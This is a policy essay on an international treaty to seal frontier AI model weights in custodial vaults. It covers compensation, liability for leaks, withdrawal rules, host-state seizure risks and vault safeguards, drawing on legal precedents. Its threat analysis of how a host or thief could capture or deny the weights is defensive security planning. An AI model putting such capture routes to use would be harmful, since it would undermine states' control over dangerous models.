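Courts normally award the market value at the time of the taking, which would depend heavily on whether they took the cap into account. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion in profit this year and half as much in each following year, or $4 billion in total. Once the cap forbids anyone to run it, the model is worth something only if the cap might end. If there is a 10% chance that the cap will end after two years, when $1 billion of profit would remain, the model is worth about $100 million. For six such models, the government would owe about $600 million if courts took the cap into account and $24 billion if they ignored it.

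The government would want the cap to take effect before the transfer, because the cap would lower the weights' value and so the compensation owed. But American courts usually ignore a fall in value caused by the same project for which the government is taking the property. Developers would argue that the cap and the transfer were a single project, and they might win. Congress could avoid years of litigation by setting a compensation formula in the law, perhaps based on training costs, although a developer could still ask a court for more.

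### The Chinese rules

China's constitution allows the state to take private property in the public interest, with compensation. Chinese law distinguishes expropriation, which transfers ownership, from requisition, which is temporary. Under the Civil Code, the state can requisition property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics, but must return it after use and pay for any damage or loss. Indefinite custody would therefore look more like expropriation.

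For both, the code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation but does not define it as market value. It recognises trade secrets as intellectual property, but its rules on taking property refer to land, buildings and movable goods. So the National People's Congress, China's legislature, would probably have to pass a special law for weights. A developer could not get that law struck down in court, because Chinese courts cannot overrule legislation as unconstitutional.

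The United States would therefore probably face a larger and less predictable bill than China for the same transfer. The treaty could leave each government to settle claims from its own developers, which would keep those claims away from the custodian but give the United States another reason to prefer sealing models at home.

### Paying for a leak

A leak from the vault could harm the developer, the member states and anyone attacked with the model. Full immunity would protect the custodian from lawsuits by all of them. The UN's convention on its immunity tries to offset that protection by requiring the organisation to provide another way to settle private disputes, but this duty is hard to enforce. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court held that the organisation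 was still immune from their lawsuit.

Claimants can't count on the member states to pay either. The International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body that tried to stabilise tin prices, ran out of money in 1985, and Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the council's creditors could not recover the debts from its members. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects is a better model for custody. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention causes damage, its members that have joined the convention are also liable, and victims can claim from them if the organisation doesn't pay within six months.

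Proving where a leak came from would be difficult, because the custodian would blame a hidden copy and the developer would blame the vault. Before sealing a model, inspectors could change some of its weights by amounts too small to affect how it works, then record the new hash. A leaked file with the same changes would have come from the vault. A clever thief could disguise the changes by altering the weights again, so a file without them would be much weaker evidence that the leak came from elsewhere.

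The treaty could avoid the argument over fault by making the custodian pay a fixed sum whenever a marked copy appears outside the vault. In the earlier example, a vault with ten models had a 3% chance of theft in a given year. If thieves took all ten and the fixed sum were $1 billion per model, the custodian's expected cost would be $300 million a year, probably far more than the guards would cost. A lower sum would be easier to insure and would still give the members a reason to pay for good security. Liability can't replace prevention, because no fund could cover a catastrophe caused by a stolen model.

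### Whether a departing state gets its weights back

A right to leave makes states more willing to join. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice, but Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre in about that time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up.

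Finke's four-month notice period is for a compute cap and does not cover stored weights. Under a cap alone, a state that withdraws still has to train a new model, which takes time and which others may detect. If the state also has a right to reclaim its old model, it can run a finished frontier model on the day its withdrawal takes effect, so the seal lasts only as long as the notice period.

A right of return would also make the custodian's voting rules much less important. Even under a 2-of-2 rule, a rival entitled to the return of its weights and key could give notice, wait four months and open its model without the other's consent. The other rival would probably give notice the same day to avoid falling behind, and states that didn't want to leave might follow, which could leave the custodian with no weights.

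The MIRI draft's twelve months would slow this without preventing it. A fixed end date causes the same problem. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, after which the members may extend it by two years or let it end if they cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. If developers got their weights back whenever the agreement ended, they could all have their chips ready for that date.

Omitting an exit clause from the treaty would only partly prevent states from withdrawing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A fundamental change of circumstances may also justify withdrawal, and Finke thinks an outside state with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI might count as such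 a change.

It would be better to let states withdraw but keep the weights sealed afterwards. The treaty could preserve the custodian's right to hold a model after the state it came from withdraws. That state would be free again to train new models, and the custodian would keep the old one, delete it under supervision or return it after a long delay.

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, five years would be a sensible delay before returning a model. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, anyone could by then lawfully match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so returning it would add little danger. If limits on research slowed the improvement to twofold a year, the delay would have to be almost seven years.

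Smaller rules could make withdrawal harder to abuse. In 1993, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended it one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. A custody treaty should require a full new notice period after any suspension. It could also include a rule from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a withdrawing state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

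The one exception could be an early return of the weights when another member has broken the agreement. A tribunal would have to confirm the breach quickly, perhaps within two weeks, and rivals might not trust it to do so. Even so, a state would have to prove that another member had cheated before it could reopen its model, whereas a simple right of return would let it do so at any time.

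## Choosing where the weights sit and preparing for seizure

A vault has to be in some country, and its immunity protects it only if that country's government respects that immunity. A host state that seizes sealed weights can open and use them (capture), or stop everyone else from using them by blocking access or destroying the tapes (denial). Defences against one can make the other easier. A second copy abroad, for example, protects against denial but gives anyone planning a capture another target.

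### What a host needs for each kind of seizure

To capture a model, a host needs the file, the keys, enough chips to run it, and enough time before other states respond. The file is the easiest of these to get. Three tapes of each of ten models, 30 cartridges in all, weigh about six kilograms and fit in a cabin suitcase. The host can take the file and the keys in one raid if they are in the same building, but the keys are much harder to get if they are in another country.

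A shortage of chips limits what a host can do with a captured model more than it prevents the capture. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills the memory of 25 H100 chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those would cost about $800,000, which any government can afford. A few dozen chips might be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers, but automating AI research would take many thousands.

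A host government that had the keys could read a tape in 83 minutes and probably run the model the same day, before other governments had agreed on a response. If it had only the encrypted tapes, it could keep them for decades and wait for somebody to leak a key or break the cipher.

Denying access to the weights requires only control of the building. A police cordon, a court order or a fire would be enough. The host would not gain a model this way, but it could use the blocked weights as a bargaining chip or stop a rival from reopening a model in an emergency. The host could also deny access by accident, if a failed attempt to seize the weights set off a device that erases the keys.

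### How long captured weights stay valuable

A captured model gives its captor an advantage only while it is better than the models everyone else can run, which isn't long in an open race. The research group Epoch AI finds that, on its own index of ability, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private data. So if a host seized a frontier model and there were no cap, anyone could download an equal one within a year, and perhaps within four months.

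A cap largely stops this catching up, because nobody may train an equal model and a model that isn't running can't be distilled. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP model under a cap of 10^24, the sealed model starts with a 100-fold advantage in training compute over any model that can lawfully be trained. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective advantage falls to 33-fold after one year, 11-fold after two and less than 4-fold after three.

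These ratios overstate the gain, because people can keep running the over-cap models whose weights are already public. A captor gains only a few months of pre-agreement progress over those models. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the dangerous ability that led states to seal the model may have appeared in those months. An unreleased model could also be further ahead.

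The temptation to seize the weights is probably strongest when the agreement is about to collapse. Until then, a captor has to hide the model or face penalties. Once everyone expects the cap to end, penalties no longer deter seizure, and a finished model gives its holder a head start over anyone who has to train one. Denying a rival its weights also does more damage then, because the rival kept them for that emergency. The custodian should therefore plan for its strongest guard in the last months of an agreement, when members may be least willing to pay for it.

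### What hosts promise

Two existing agreements show what a host can promise. Estonia keeps copies of government data in a "data embassy", a room in a Luxembourg data centre, under the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017). According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia wanted a special agreement because it did not want to be the first to test in court whether the Vienna Convention, which protects embassies, also covers servers.

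In Kazakhstan, the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for nuclear fuel. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) sets out the terms. The two sides signed the agreement in August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017, according to the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement*.

| Clause | Estonia's data in Luxembourg | The IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan |
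|---|---|---|
| Entry | Officials need Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes in a fire or similar emergency | Officials need the IAEA director general's consent, except for regulatory inspections and emergencies |
| Search and attachment (seizure by court order) | Forbidden for the premises and the data | Forbidden for all IAEA property, whoever holds it |
| Transit | Diplomatic couriers and any form of encryption | No import or export bans, but the IAEA must list goods 90 days ahead and give transport details 30 days ahead |
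| Power and network | Working premises, and an embassy's priority if communications fail | Electricity, internet and satellite links, with the priority of the most important state bodies |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators, with a deadline of three months for appointing them | Three arbitrators, with up to six months for each of two rounds of appointments |
| Ending | 24 months' notice | Renewable ten-year terms, or one year's notice after a serious breach |

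The same emergency exceptions would be dangerous in an agreement on weights. Kazakhstan may enter the site without consent even when there is only a threat of an emergency, and police responding to a reported gas leak would have ample time to remove a suitcase of tapes holding the weights. A weights agreement could let firefighters into the building but not into a fireproof safe inside it. It should also copy Kazakhstan's duty to make sure the site's operator records every such entry and reports it to the IAEA.

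The Kazakh clause on search and confiscation is a better model for weights than Luxembourg's, because it covers property that the IAEA manages as well as property it owns. Luxembourg's version works for Estonia because Estonia owns everything it stores there. The Kazakh clause also rules out interference by the legislature, so a new law would not excuse a breach.

A host country can guarantee transit only within its own borders. The IAEA needed a separate agreement with Russia, signed in June 2015, before it could move uranium to and from landlocked Kazakhstan, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. Moving tapes is easier because they can leave by air, but the custodian would still need permission to fly over neighbouring countries. The custodian should also have the right to leave without giving 90 days' notice. Inspectors from both rivals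 would have to travel with the tapes, because a sudden departure could otherwise look like theft.

Tapes need little electricity, so batteries and a generator could run the cameras, alarms and climate control for days. The vault should have no internet connection, but it needs an alarm line that the host cannot cut. The Kazakh agreement guarantees unhindered access to satellite communications and lets the IAEA install its own equipment to guard against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. Both terms are worth copying, but another, under which Kazakhstan provides storage for one euro a year, is less attractive for weights because the host also pays many of the people at the site.

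Arbitration would be too slow to stop a seizure. Under the Kazakh agreement, appointing the arbitrators could take a year, after which the president of the International Court of Justice would fill any empty seats. That may be fast enough for disputes about taxes or visas, but for urgent ones the parties should appoint a tribunal before the first tape arrives and let it issue orders within a day.

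The clauses on ending the agreements are more useful. When Estonia's agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect the data as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, so Estonians have good reason to plan for an occupier who claims to speak for them. A weights agreement would need a similar rule for coups and rival governments. Under the Kazakh agreement, Kazakhstan must pay to move the uranium if its own breach forces the uranium out of the country.

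Luxembourg has little use for the Estonian government records it stores, and Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, has little to gain from the uranium it stores. A host of frontier weights would be tempted to take them, and neither agreement has been tested against that kind of temptation.

### Belgium and the Russian reserves

Belgium has resisted pressure from its allies to use foreign property held in the country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze Russian central bank reserves. Kramp-Karrenbauer, Loiseau and Dixon (2026), in *Why the EU should take custody of the immobilised Russian accounts*, put the total at €210 billion, with €185 billion of it at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear reported €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to RT's *Euroclear хранил на своём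 балансе €204 млрд российских активов на конец сентября* (2026). This figure is higher than €185 billion probably because it includes the assets of other Russian owners.

The freeze has denied Russia its reserves for more than four years. Using the money has been much harder. The European Commission proposed lending Ukraine cash linked to the reserves, but Belgium feared that Russia would win large sums in compensation. At a summit on 18 December 2025, Belgium persuaded the other EU members to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026).

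In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the Commission to try again. By September it had resumed work, and one option was to move the money to a new entity outside Belgium, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). Kramp-Karrenbauer and her co-authors had proposed such a transfer, in which a new EU body would take over the accounts and the debt to Russia, and the EU would cover any losses of member states and banks. The Russian central bank would remain the owner, but the EU could later decide how to use the funds. Changing the custodian can therefore prepare for a seizure even if the owner stays the same.

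On 21 October, Belgian prime minister Bart De Wever said he was certain that the Commission would not reopen the debate (The Brussels Times, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*, 2026). Russia's central bank asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to collect Euroclear's documents. The court is due to hear the case in February and March 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*, 2026). In mid-November, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said that no amount of capital would let the company survive a forced transfer of the Russian assets, which make up more than 80% of its balance sheet (Kommersant, *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы*, 2026). In late 2026, Russia still owned the reserves, and they remained frozen.

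Belgium held out largely because it might have had to pay. The €185 billion equals roughly 30% of the country's annual economic output. Its allies responded by offering to take over the risk, which would remove Belgium's main reason to refuse. A custody treaty should therefore make a host liable for a capture and forbid other members from promising to cover its losses.

The comparison with weights is limited. If a host takes money from an account, the owner knows how much is missing and can sue for it, but a host could copy a model, leave the tapes in place and deny having copied it. Compensation can replace lost money but cannot recall a copied model. Belgium's caution is therefore better evidence about whether a host would seize weights openly than about whether it would copy them secretly.

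### Israel and the UNRWA premises

Israel's dispute with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, shows what can happen when a host regards an international organisation as an enemy. Israel joined the UN's convention on immunity in 1949, promising not to enter or confiscate UN premises. In October 2024, its parliament voted to ban UNRWA from operating on territory that Israel considers its own. The government then cancelled a 1967 agreement on the agency's work. In October 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that Israel had to respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's. Two months later, the Israeli parliament voted to cut off electricity and water to the agency's buildings.

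On 24 August 2026, Israeli forces seized UNRWA's Qalandiya Training Centre in occupied East Jerusalem. They closed a nearby checkpoint and expelled the staff, according to Wiredesk's *Israeli forces seize UNRWA training centre in occupied East Jerusalem* (2026). i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the seizure by accusing UNRWA employees of involvement in terrorism and the attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli officials also said the Jewish National Fund, which acquires land for Jewish settlement, had owned the site since 1937. The city began turning it into an educational and community complex.

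The UN could do little except protest. Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the "unlawful entry" and demanded the site's return (Arab News, *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center*, 2026). By 27 August, a senior UNRWA official was saying Israel had seized the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem (Middle East Monitor, *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem*, 2026). UNRWA also accused the city of taking its facilities in Shuafat, another part of East Jerusalem, but the city disputes this (The Jerusalem Post, *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*).

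Inviolability offered little protection against a government that could cite a domestic law, a property claim and a security accusation. Israel also seems to have expected milder consequences for breaking its promise than Belgium did. A custodian should at least avoid disputed territory and settle who owns the land before it builds.

Weights would be easier to protect than UNRWA's training centre because they can be moved. The first ban came 22 months before the centre was seized, and a custodian with that much warning could have moved its tapes to another country. But a seizure of weights would be harder to undo. Israel wanted the agency gone, not the contents of the building, and the UN can still use the site if Israel gives it back. If a host took tapes and returned them a week later, the other states would have to assume that it had kept a copy.

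### A great power, a small neutral state or several sites

A great power is the most dangerous host if it seizes the weights, because it has the chips and engineers to use a model immediately and other states would struggle to punish it. It is also the hardest host for outsiders to steal from or intimidate. If it already has better models, it has little reason to seize someone else's, though it may still want to deny them to a rival.

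A small neutral state could buy enough chips to run a captured model but would find it much harder to turn the model into lasting power. Sanctions would also hurt it more. Its reputation may matter too. In *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, the Luxembourg government said that hosting Estonia's data fitted its plan to become a trusted digital centre for Europe, and that Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" there in July 2021. If Luxembourg breached one agreement, it could lose its other customers.

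However, a small host may be unable to resist a large neighbour, and its neutrality can change. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia within days of the 2022 invasion. The rivals should ask which of them could put more pressure on a proposed host, and whether its current government is friendly.

Using several sites reduces dependence on any one host, but the risks of capture and denial depend on what each site holds. Suppose each country has a 2% chance of trying to capture whatever it holds and a 10% chance of blocking access to it, and that countries act independently. To capture the weights, a country needs one copy of the file and one complete key. Denial succeeds if nobody else can combine a copy with a complete key.

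| Where the file and the key are | Chance of capture | Chance of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one country | 2% | 10% |
| A copy of both in each of two countries | 4% | 1% |
| The file in one country, the key in another | 0.04% | 19% |
| The file in two countries, the key in two others | 0.16% | 2% |

The last layout is much safer than a single vault against both kinds of seizure, but it needs four hosts to cooperate. The figures are illustrative, and the benefit depends heavily on the hosts acting independently. If a country with the file and a country with the key were allies and acted together, the chance of capture would return to about 2%. Splitting the key into shares, so that no single country holds all of it, would reduce that risk.

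### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept abroad | A host that takes the tapes cannot read them | A lawful opening takes days, and the countries holding the keys can block it |
| No computing hardware on site | A thief has to move the tapes before copying or running them | Inspectors have to bring equipment for every check |
| Erasure on tampering | An intruder loses the key needed to read the tapes | A false alarm can make a copy unreadable |
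| Duplicate vaults | A model survives if one host blocks or destroys its copy | Each vault needs guards and a host agreement, and gives thieves another target |

If the keys are held abroad, each vault's copy of the weights should have its own key. If a host seized the tapes in one of two vaults, the other members could then destroy that vault's key to make the stolen tapes useless, while keeping access to the copy in the second vault. If both vaults used the same key, destroying it would make both copies useless. The members would have to act quickly, and everyone holding the key would have to destroy it, so this doesn't help if one of them is working with the host.

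A ban on computing hardware has to include tape drives, because a drive could be used to copy the tapes. Inspectors still need one to check that the tapes are readable and that their hashes match. They should bring the drive and a simple computer with them, watch both throughout, and destroy any memory in them before they leave. At 83 minutes a tape, checking 30 tapes takes about 42 hours, or roughly a working week. A yearly check would probably be often enough.

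Erasing data in response to tampering works only for keys, which a chip can erase almost instantly. Overwriting a full tape takes about as long as reading it, and an intruder could leave with the cartridge before it finished. If the main keys are abroad, the vault could add another layer of encryption whose key exists only in a tamper-resistant box on site. The host would then need both the intact box and the foreign keys to decrypt the weights.

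However, a host could deliberately trigger the box to deny the custodian access to the weights. A few blows with a hammer might be enough to erase them. Duplicate vaults make this risk more acceptable, because the host would destroy only one copy. A custodian with a single vault should probably do without automatic erasure.

A second vault need not be expensive. If it has about 15 guards and each costs $150,000 a year, guarding it would cost about $2.3 million a year, not counting technicians and the building. Finding a second host that both rivals accept would be much harder than paying for the vault.

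### Warning signs and how to respond

The UNRWA case suggests that an open seizure may follow months or years of smaller steps. The custodian's members should agree in advance how to respond to each step, since they will be tempted to wait for better evidence.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The host's parliament considers a law limiting the custodian's rights | Ask the tribunal for a ruling and prepare the other vault to receive the tapes |
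| A public body claims the land or sends a tax bill | Contest the claim, but pay any disputed sum into a blocked account so that it cannot justify a raid |
| Officials accuse the staff of spying or terrorism | Invite an outside investigation and suspend anyone facing credible evidence |
| The host cuts power or communications | Switch to batteries and satellite links, and send more inspectors |
| Police or firefighters ask for repeated emergency access | Escort them, check the safe after every visit and report each entry to all members |
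| Another state offers to cover the host's legal losses | Demand that it withdraw the offer, and move the tapes if it refuses |
| The host gives notice that it will end the agreement | Move the tapes early in the notice period, while the host is still cooperating |
| Police close the roads around the vault | Send the alarm and prepare to destroy that vault's keys |

Moving the tapes too early could offend a host that meant no harm, and a hostile host might seize them as soon as it noticed the packing. The custodian could make departures routine by exchanging tapes between its vaults once or twice a year, on dates that only the inspectors know. An evacuation would then look like an ordinary exchange until the tapes had left the country. Thieves could target any of these journeys, but the keys would be kept elsewhere and the other vault would still have a copy.

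The decision to destroy keys is harder, because nobody can reverse it. If the custodian waits for proof that the host has taken the tapes, the host may already have the keys. If it acts on a false alarm, it loses a usable copy. The members could instead agree that the holders will destroy a vault's keys if inspectors from both rivals cannot confirm within six hours that the safe is closed. They should do this only while the duplicate is safe. Otherwise, a host with a hidden copy might stage an alarm to make its rivals destroy theirs.
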